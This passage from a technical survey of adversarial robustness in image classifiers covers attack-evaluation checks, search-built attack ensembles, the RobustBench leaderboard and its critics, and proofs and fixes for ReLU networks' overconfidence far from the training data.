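The unaltered image belongs to the inner class, so every edge point is an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that finds none has failed. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random points in the ball, because a test that random guessing can pass is no use for judging the attack.

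Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to 13 published defences for the $\ell_\infty$ threat model, and the original attacks failed it for 11. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The attack that Sarkar and colleagues had used on their own defence scored 0.04 on the check. Its code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. With those statistics fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The robust accuracy of a defence by Yang and colleagues, which tries to detect adversarial examples, fell from 99% to below 12%, because the original attack had ignored the detector.

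Two flawed evaluations passed the check. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators ran it against the predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The check could not reveal this error because the altered network classifies every unaltered image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images, which made the test too easy.

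Zimmermann and colleagues also checked the stronger attacks that had later broken these defences, and four of them failed the check as well. Two were single attacks from AutoAttack, one on Zhang and Xu's network and one on a network by Mustafa and colleagues. Both had greatly lowered the measured accuracy, but they were probably not the best attacks for those networks. On Mustafa's network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 8.16% accuracy and did poorly on harder versions of the check, while FAB left 0.71% and kept a perfect score. The full AutoAttack ensemble includes both attacks, so its result on this network is more trustworthy than Auto-PGD's score suggests.

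The check can show when an adaptive attack is necessary, but it does not replace one. A sensible order is to run AutoAttack first, apply the check to it, and design a new attack if the score is low or the defence has a part that AutoAttack was not built for.

### Ensembles built by search

Other researchers have kept the idea of a standard ensemble but let a program choose the attacks. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) start with an empty ensemble and repeatedly add the attack that fools the most additional images per iteration. For example, an attack that fools 20 new images in 50 iterations is chosen over one that fools 30 in 100. The researchers built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ and one for $\ell_2$, each on a single network, and ran them on 45 leading defences.

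In 29 cases they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before, but mostly by very little. On 19 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks tested under $\ell_\infty$, the improvement over AutoAttack was below 0.2 points, though it reached 1.44 points on one ImageNet network. The saving in time matters more. The program could use at most 1,000 iterations per image, while AutoAttack's gradient attacks use up to 1,900 and Square Attack adds up to 5,000 queries.

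Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the strongest CIFAR-10 defence. It reduced accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for their general ensemble and 66.58% for AutoAttack. The specialised ensemble combines four familiar attacks, with 664 iterations in total, from the same pool as the general one. A 20-point gain from recombining those attacks is hard to believe without independent replication.

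Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent challenge to AutoAttack in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They also build ensembles by adding attacks greedily, but each attack in their pool looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so one run gives the accuracy at every perturbation size. They chose the ensembles on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with up to 12,000 passes per image.

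The table compares the largest ensembles with AutoAttack at AutoAttack's usual budgets. A positive gain means that the new ensemble left a lower accuracy.

| Threat model | Average gain over AutoAttack | Networks where the new ensemble was at least as strong |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 1.5 points | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.6 points | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | −0.2 points | 5 of 13 |

None of the 13 test networks behind the $\ell_2$ gain had been adversarially trained for $\ell_2$. Five of the 17 networks used to build the ensembles had, one of them for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ as well. On those five, the new ensemble tied with AutoAttack four times and was 0.1 points weaker once. Its advantage therefore seems to be on networks attacked under a threat model they were not trained for. On one such ImageNet network, trained for $\ell_\infty$, accuracy under $\ell_2$ fell from 20.3% to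 15.5%.

The attacks also used unequal amounts of computation, which Cinà and colleagues list among the common faults in attack comparisons. AutoAttack used between 192 and about 7,000 passes per image on the 13 networks, since it stops early on easy images, while the new ensemble could use 12,000. Under $\ell_2$, this difference does not explain the result, because the ensemble's 4,000-pass version also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks.

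Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient attacks, so it cannot properly test defences that mask gradients or have parts without a derivative. Many of the largest drops in robust accuracy in 2020 came from such defences.

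## RobustBench, the public leaderboard built with EPFL and Princeton

Croce and Hein compared 49 networks in 2020, but their comparison began to go out of date as soon as someone published a new defence. They kept an online list of AutoAttack results, which became the starting point for RobustBench later that year. Croce and colleagues wanted to show which of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had really improved robustness. Earlier competitions closed on a fixed date, so they missed later defences. The website RobustML collected claims and outside evaluations, but it ran no standard attack, and outsiders sent in evaluations too rarely.

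### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. Only CIFAR-10 has an $\ell_2$ ranking, with a budget of 0.5.

All three datasets have a separate ranking for common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, which involve no attacker. A program corrupts each image in 15 ways at five strengths, and the score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations.

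AutoAttack is slow on robust networks, taking 11.8 hours on one graphics card for a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues therefore drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random and use the same sample for every model. Networks may scale the images to different sizes, because an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each value separately and is therefore comparable across sizes. When the team repeated the evaluation of four networks with four random seeds each, robust accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.02 percentage points.

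### Three kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues exclude models that a standard attack cannot test properly, because they prefer reliable figures to covering every defence.

RobustBench requires models to have gradients that are not generally zero. For example, if a defence rounds the input to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack then fail, attacks that don't use gradients are weaker, and an evaluator would have to choose a substitute gradient for each defence. The rule probably excludes few competitive defences, because Croce and colleagues knew of none that had achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

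A model must also give the same answer every time it sees the same image. Attacks can average the gradients of a random model, but this does not always help enough, and the model's robust accuracy can change from run to run. This rule has a bigger drawback, because randomness can genuinely improve robustness and some certificates depend on it.

Finally, RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. Gradients through such a loop are hard to compute, and attackers usually need to design losses by hand. The rule excludes a whole line of research on test-time defences. Croce and colleagues hoped to develop a standard test for these defences, but in their 2022 study with DeepMind they had to choose an attack separately for each of the nine they evaluated.

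The team acknowledges that the rules may discourage research on the excluded defences, and has promised to relax them once reliable tests exist. In February 2026, the project's description by Croce and colleagues still listed all three rules.

### Submissions and the "best known" column

Anyone may propose a model if it satisfies the three rules and a publicly available paper describes the method. The submitter must give the team the trained weights but need not make them public. The team then runs AutoAttack itself. It may temporarily list a model without having its weights, using the submitter's own AutoAttack result, but it marks the entry as unverified and can remove it later.

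With permission, the team adds the weights to the Model Zoo, a collection from which users can load a network with two lines of code. By late 2021 it held more than 80 models. Researchers had often tested new attacks on the same two or three adversarially trained networks, which made progress hard to see. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points. Researchers can now compare attacks on dozens of networks.

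Each entry shows its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that AutoAttack or any other attack has achieved. The second figure determines the rank. In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ page of RobustBench listed 98 defended networks and one undefended network, and the two figures differed by more than half a percentage point for only four of them. This agreement is weaker evidence that AutoAttack is reliable than it looks, since few outsiders may have tried other attacks on most of these networks.

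One of the four exceptions is Kang and colleagues' network with the differential-equation layer. Its accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack but falls to 64.20% on transferred adversarial examples, below the 66.56% of the network without the layer.

### The warning flag

A network by Xiao and colleagues has the largest difference between the two columns. Each of its layers keeps only the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps and gradients are unreliable.

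Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50% on the 10,000 test images, and more than 10 points of that drop came from Square Attack, after the gradient attacks had finished. A large drop at that stage is one sign that the gradient attacks got stuck, so Croce and colleagues suspected that 18.50% was still too high. They ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

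The team turned this case into an automatic warning. AutoAttack now raises a flag if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 20 images. The flag means that the reported robust accuracy may be too high and that somebody should design an adaptive attack. In April 2026 RobustBench flagged two CIFAR-10 networks, Xiao's and Kang's. It listed the flag as "Unknown" for 32 entries, mostly older ones.

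RobustBench did not flag MeanSparse, a method from 2024. It modifies a network after adversarial training by removing small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. The idea is that an attacker depends on these deviations more than the classifier does. Where MeanSparse removes a deviation, its output stays constant and passes back no gradient, which probably weakened the gradient attacks. Enough other features still carry gradients for the model to satisfy RobustBench's rules.

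Evaluators later ran both versions of Auto-PGD with a smooth substitute for the MeanSparse step when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with cleaning steps in 2018. The table gives robust accuracy in percent from the RobustBench pages for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as of April 2026.

| Dataset and original network | Original network, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
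|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |

AutoAttack showed a gain of one to two points in each case. The adapted attack turned every gain into a loss, of 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and up to 2.1 on CIFAR-10. The flag could not reveal this because it is raised only when Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks miss, and here it evidently found almost none.

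Readers can easily miss the correction if they use the wrong column. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy robust networks lose, names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. By best known accuracy, it ranks second, behind the network it was meant to improve.

### Confidence, fairness and privacy in the 2021 collection

Croce and colleagues also used the leaderboard's collection of robust networks to study what else adversarial training changes. Their 2021 analysis compares networks that come from different papers and vary in size and training data, so its correlations do not isolate the effect of robustness.

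The RobustBench team measured calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences. If a classifier is 60% confident on 100 images and gets 85 right, the difference for that group is 25 percentage points.

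Most of the $\ell_\infty$-robust networks were underconfident. Their average calibration error was 21%, and the worst reached 70%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Only the ordinary network and one by Ding and colleagues, whose training method does not use a fixed budget, were overconfident. Dividing the logits by a suitable number below 1, which raises confidence, removed much of the error, but the robust networks were still somewhat worse calibrated than the ordinary one.

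Low confidence did not make these networks better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Croce and colleagues tested how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, photographs of house numbers and pictures of textures. The $\ell_\infty$-robust networks generally had a lower AUROC than ordinary ones, even when trained on extra data. The $\ell_2$-robust networks did about as well as ordinary ones. Augustin, Meinke and Hein's network did better, but they had also trained it to have low confidence on OOD inputs.

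Robustness also varied widely between classes. Deer, for example, lost far more accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks than other classes. To compare networks, the team divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by its average. This ratio fell as average robustness rose, and the team concluded that making models more robust reduces the differences between classes. But the ratio would fall even if those differences stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that the weakest classes caught up. For example, a standard deviation of 10 points gives a ratio of 0.20 at an average of 50% and 0.17 at an average of 60%.

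The RobustBench paper also measures privacy leakage by testing whether a network's confidence reveals if an image was in its training set. Earlier work had suggested that adversarial training makes this easier to detect. The networks in the collection differed greatly in how much they leaked, and some leaked less than an ordinary network. The gap between accuracy on training images and on new images explained most of the leakage, while robust accuracy was not strongly related to leakage.

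### The leaders in 2026 and what drove the gains

The table compares the best network published by the end of 2020 with the leader in early 2026, ranked by best known robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 $\ell_2$ and ImageNet figures come from Croce and colleagues' model list as of February 2026, and the other two come from the April pages.

| Ranking | Best from 2020 | Leader in 2026 | Leader's accuracy without attack | Leader published |
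|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 65.87% | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 80.53% | 84.97% | 95.54% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 36.88% | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 38.14% | 59.68% | 78.62% | 2023 |

All the leaders still build on adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gains came largely from more and better training images. Several teams trained the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on different data:

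| Training images | Year | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 2020 | 57.14% |
| With extra images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 65.87% |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 64.20% |
| With 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 66.10% |
| With 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 2023 | 70.69% |

The teams also changed their training methods between these results, so the differences do not measure the effect of data alone. The current leader uses a larger network and 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. RobustBench marks it as having used no extra data because the extra-data column does not count synthetic images, though a footnote to the entry mentions them.

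The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. They fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which are formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. According to these laws, earlier leading methods used more computation than necessary for the robustness they reached.

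On ImageNet, new architectures mattered more. The best networks in 2020 were ResNets. The leaders now are modern convolutional networks and large transformers, which compare all patches of an image with one another. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme that worked for both. They also replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes that were not used in training.

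Progress on the leaderboard has since slowed or stopped. Bunzel reported in July 2026 that neither CIFAR-10 ranking contains a model published after 2024. The top two ImageNet networks differ by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images. In August 2025 the leading entries in the CIFAR-10 corruption ranking, tied at 92.78%, dated from 2021 and early 2022. In May 2026 the newest announcement on Croce and colleagues' software page was four years old.

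On CIFAR-10, this looks more like a lack of interest than a limit on progress. The leader still loses 20 points of accuracy under attack, and the 2024 entry beat its best predecessor by 2.6 points. The ranking might therefore not reflect the best robust networks of 2026. It could also be that few researchers want to pay for training on hundreds of millions of images to gain a point or two on very small photographs.

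### Objections to the threat model

Critics doubt that resistance to small $\ell_p$ changes at a fixed budget is a good measure of security. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, object that the budget is arbitrary and that tiny images do not reflect the difficulty of real tasks. They also point out that many attacks produce pixel values that a real image file cannot store because they fall between two brightness steps.

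The choice of budget can change a ranking. Maho and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the size $D$ of the change grows:

$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\, e^{-\lambda D}$$

Maho and colleagues therefore report the half-distortion $D_{1/2} = \ln 2 / \lambda$, the change that halves the original accuracy. Suppose network A starts at 90% with a half-distortion of 1, and network B starts at 60% with a half-distortion of 2. A leads 64% to 50% at a budget of 0.5, but B leads 30% to 22.5% at a budget of 2. RobustBench would show only one of these results, while Maho and colleagues would report each network's accuracy and half-distortion separately.

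In their own white-box tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a half-distortion of 0.10 brightness steps per value, and an adversarially trained one had 2.56. The robust network was about 25 times harder to fool by this measure, but both distortions are small, and its accuracy without an attack was 60.8%, compared with 77.9% for the ordinary network.

RobustBench partly answered the complaint about tiny images by adding ImageNet. It still uses a fixed perturbation budget, which Croce and colleagues defend as the established value in the literature. They accept some of the broader criticism, writing that a good rank does not guarantee that a model is safe in the real world. Their threat model is realistic when an attacker can submit a digital file directly, for example to get past an ad blocker or a copyright filter, but an attacker who has to fool a camera faces different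 constraints.

They also defend $\ell_p$ robustness as useful beyond security. Robust networks can be easier to interpret and better starting points for training on new tasks, and adversarial training can improve accuracy on ordinary images or robustness to changes not seen in training. These are reasons to study $\ell_p$ robustness, but they don't make the attack more realistic.

An example from RobustBench shows how narrow the protection can be. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three $\ell_\infty$-robust networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average over all corruptions. In the corruption ranking, the ordinary network reaches 73.46% and the best $\ell_\infty$-robust network reaches 82.82%, though the robust network also had extra training data.

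In 2021 the team planned to add other threat models, including patches that cover part of an image and combinations of several norms, but neither had a ranking in February 2026. The main later addition, in 2022, was a second set of ImageNet corruptions, which uses scene geometry to produce more realistic fog, focus blur and motion blur.

### The accuracy cost of robustness

A robust network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one, which matters to anyone who expects few attacks. Bunzel argues that papers hide this loss of accuracy by reporting a robust network's accuracy without that of a comparable undefended network. A company that reads "84%" cannot tell whether it would lose two points or ten. He compared all 186 defended networks in the four $\ell_p$ rankings with several undefended baselines. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images,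 in percentage points.

| Ranking | Defended networks | Loss against the best undefended network | Loss against the same architecture undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because it separates the effect of adversarial training from the effect of using an older or smaller network. Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 networks, including 10 on CIFAR-100, and used a related architecture for most of the rest. The table leaves out those substitutes. The averages also include many weak defences from 2018 to 2020, so they overstate the loss for someone choosing a network today. The study also calls for some caution because, according to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network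 exceeds 64% accuracy on unaltered images, but the average in the study's own tables is 87.49%.

Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that every network with high $\ell_\infty$ robustness on CIFAR-10 was noticeably less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary one, and that extra training data reduced the loss. They found no such loss for $\ell_2$, where the best robust network reached 95.74% on unaltered images and their undefended network reached 94.78%.

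That comparison favors the robust network, which had extra training data and a larger architecture. The undefended baseline is also rather weak, a WideResNet-28-10 for which Bunzel cites an accuracy of 96.0%. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings include an undefended network at the bottom, but the CIFAR-100 ranking has none.

Some newer entries lose less ordinary accuracy by combining two networks. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 83.08% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.80% under attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. It gains almost eight points of ordinary accuracy and loses less than one point under attack, but it has to run two large networks on every image.

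## The proof that ReLU networks are overconfident far from the training data

AutoAttack and RobustBench test classifiers on images that differ from real ones by a few brightness steps. Hein and colleagues instead studied inputs very far from the training data and proved that an ordinary network almost always classifies them with near-total confidence. Their theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling and a linear output layer. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

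Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a factor $\alpha$. For an image, this multiplies every pixel value, so a large enough factor makes the pixels brighter than white. The theorem states that for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty$$

where $p_k(\alpha x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ at the scaled input. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, so random noise has no chance of hitting one. The winning class depends on the direction of $x$ and need not have anything to do with the input.

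### The proof in three steps

1. **The network is affine on each of finitely many regions.** An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Each hidden unit either passes its value on or outputs 0. As long as the pattern of active and inactive units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so every logit is an affine function of the input. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit. They therefore form a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns.
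2. **A ray from the origin finally stays in one region.** Suppose the ray kept changing regions forever. Since there are finitely many, it would have to return to a region that it had left. But a convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains everything between them, so the ray could not have left. It therefore changes regions only finitely often.
3. **In the last region, one logit grows fastest.** There the logit of class $k$ is $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of the region's matrix and $a_k$ a constant. It grows along the ray with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. If class $k^*$ has the largest slope, its probability is

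$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum vanishes and the probability tends to 1.

The smallest example has one input number $x$ and two classes with logits $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. It has two linear regions, the positive and the negative numbers. At $x = 2$ the logits are 2 and 0, and the confidence is 0.88. At $x = 10$ the confidence is 0.99995. If all the training inputs lay between −2 and 2, the classifier would be far more confident at 10 than on any training example. The gap between the logits grows linearly, but each further unit of distance divides the probability of the other class by about 2.7.

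### When two classes grow equally fast

The proof needs one class to have the largest slope along $x$, without ties. Classes $k$ and $l$ tie if $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle = 0$. If the rows $v_k$ and $v_l$ differ, this happens only on a hyperplane, which has zero volume, so the theorem holds for "almost every" input. If the rows are identical, the two classes tie for every input in the region. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no region's matrix has two identical rows.

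Adding a third class with logit $\max(0, x) - 1$ to the example breaks this assumption. For positive $x$, the first and third logits both have slope 1 and always differ by 1, so the confidence tends to 73% instead of 100%. Hein and colleagues find such ties hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. A tie in one outer region would also affect only inputs whose rays end in that region. Ties in all the outer regions would get around the theorem, but Hein and colleagues left open how to train a network to have them.

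### Why adjusting the output does not help

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a number $T$. This divides every slope by $T$ too, so the same class's logit still grows fastest. With $T = 10$, the confidence in the example falls to 0.73 at $x = 10$ but is still 0.99995 at $x = 100$. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. Hein and colleagues point out that this change moves the input in the direction that increases confidence, so it cannot help here either.

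A reject option based on a confidence threshold fails for a similar reason. Far enough out, the confidence exceeds any threshold below 100%.

Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques operating on the classifier's output cannot recognise these inputs. That is right for the class probabilities but too strong for the logits. In the example, an input at 10 has a logit of 10, while no training input between −2 and 2 has one above 2, so the input could be detected from its logit.

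### Radial basis function networks

Overconfidence far away is not inevitable for classifiers in general. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distance $d_i(x)$ between the input and each training point $i$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i} w_{ki}\, \exp\left(-\gamma\, d_i(x)^2\right)$$

The network learns the weights $w_{ki}$. Each training point's contribution to the logits shrinks with distance, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Far from all training points, every logit is close to 0 and the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

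Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let $d_{\min}$ be the distance to the nearest training point. For every pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let $A$ be the largest of these sums. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$\gamma\, d_{\min}^2 \ge \ln A - \ln \ln(1 + K\epsilon)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, every probability lies between 9% and 11% when the nearest training point is at least 2.16 away. Narrowing the range to 9.9%–10.1% increases this distance only to 2.63. Hein and colleagues called finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Meinke and Hein later provided such a guarantee with their CCU method, which adds a model of where the data lie.

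### The scaling test and the limits of the pixel range

To see how far from the training data the overconfidence starts, Hein and colleagues applied the theorem's scaling to normally trained networks. They generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise and, for each one, searched for the smallest scaling factor, at least 1, that made the network 99.9% confident. They then projected the scaled images back to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1 and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

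| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Confidence above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

On MNIST, making the noise 1.5 times as bright was typically enough to produce a high-confidence prediction. Training with ACET, the group's method for lowering confidence on noise, raised the required factor on three of the four datasets but could not eliminate the overconfidence, as the theorem predicts.

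The projection matters because the theorem proves nothing about valid images. Pixel values cannot exceed white, so a ray leaves the range of real images after a limited distance, perhaps long before it reaches its last region. The results in the last column are therefore empirical. Projecting an image also takes it off the ray. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the noise values end up at their maximum, which gives a nearly white image with scattered specks. Such an image is a valid input, but hardly anyone would submit one by accident. The test shows that an ordinary network can be very confident on meaningless images within the pixel range, but it is weak evidence of how the network handles photographs of unfamiliar objects.

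The theorem applies more directly to inputs with no natural upper limit, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) derives a corollary of the theorem for models that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and the time of a future visit. It reports that, on synthetic and real data, the predictions reach their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the known visits.

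### Averaging over uncertain weights

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the architecture could solve the problem completely. Hein then worked on a different solution with two other Tübingen researchers, Agustinus Kristiadi and Philipp Hennig. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, even though the training data rarely determine it exactly. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi et al., 2020) replaces these values with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights and averages the predictions over it.

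They mostly obtain the distribution with a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. It measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss rises slowly, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so the distribution is wide.

For two classes, let $f(x)$ be the difference between their logits and $v(x)$ its variance under the distribution over weights. The averaged confidence is then approximately the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$ of

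$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}$$

Far from the data, $f$ and the square root of the variance both grow in proportion to the distance, so $z$ tends to a constant. In the earlier example, the difference between the logits is $x$. If the weight that multiplies $x$ has a standard deviation of 1, the variance is $x^2$. The confidence is then 0.78 at $x = 2$ and 0.83 at $x = 10$, and it stays at about 0.83 however large $x$ gets.

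The decision boundary does not move, because $z$ is zero exactly where $f$ is zero. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that the limit stays below 100% even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. This version took 1.7 seconds on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and at least 100 for the versions that treat all layers' weights as uncertain.

More uncertainty lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. With a standard deviation of 3, the confidence in the example never goes above 63%, but it is also only 63% at $x = 2$. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the amount of uncertainty by rewarding high confidence on real images and low confidence on uniform noise.

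Their proof covers only two classes. They tested networks with more classes on noise images scaled by a factor of 2,000. The table gives the average confidence in percent, and the column for all layers shows one of the two versions they tried.

| Training set | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Uncertain last layer | Uncertainty in all layers | Ideal (uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 | 10 |
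| SVHN | 98.7 | 98.4 | 27.5 | 62.4 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 61.8 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 37.1 | 1 |

The last-layer version did very well on three datasets and failed on MNIST. Its average confidence was 98.4% on real digits, lower than on the scaled noise, so the AUROC was only about 0.10. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods performed well on such inputs, which overlooks this case. The test was also fairly easy, since the noise was a scaled-up version of the noise they used for tuning.

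Confidence bounded below 100% can still be high. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining overconfidence to the variance, which grows only quadratically with distance because the network has finitely many ReLU units. They add a Gaussian process that behaves like infinitely many ReLU units spread over the input space. Its variance grows cubically, so the denominator of $z$ outgrows the numerator and the predicted probabilities approach uniform, for any number of classes.

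The extra variance is negligible near the origin, so a user can centre the data there and add the process to a trained network without changing its average output. In the example, adding $0.01x^3$ to the variance leaves the confidence at 0.78 at $x = 2$. The confidence falls to 0.62 at $x = 1{,}000$ and 0.51 at $x = 100{,}000$, so it can approach its guaranteed limit very slowly as $x$ grows.

### An extra class that grows faster

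Another way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to add a "none of these" class and train it on unrelated images. The theorem still applies with an ordinary extra class, because the enlarged network is also a ReLU network. Far from the training data, it will give some class near-certain confidence, and that class may be one of the original ones.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed how the extra logit grows. In their method, PreLoad, the original classes still use a weighted sum of the features $G(x)$ from the network's last hidden layer. The extra class uses the squared features:

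$$z_{K+1}(x) = w^\top G(x)^2 + b, \qquad \text{with every entry of } w \text{ positive}$$

When the features grow in proportion to the distance, the extra logit grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds all the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that the confidence in an original class cannot tend to 100%, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, under a condition on the rows similar to Hein's, they prove that almost every input is assigned to the extra class once it is scaled up far enough.

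In the example, the features are $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and their squares add up to $x^2$. If the extra logit is $0.1x^2 - 3$, the classifier is 87% confident in the first class at $x = 2$ and 95% confident at $x = 10$. The extra class becomes the most likely at about $x = 12.4$, and by $x = 20$ the first class has almost no probability. The distance at which this happens depends on the learned weights, and the proof does not specify it.

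Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 random images. They compared PreLoad with an ordinary extra class and with DDU, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features and rejects inputs that have low density under that mixture. The table gives the false positive rate at 95%, in percent. "Far" means noise images multiplied by 10,000. "Realistic" is an average over six OOD test sets, most of them ordinary image collections.

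| Method | MNIST, far | MNIST, realistic | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 10.9 | 100.0 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| DDU | 0.0 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary extra class | 0.0 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.9 |

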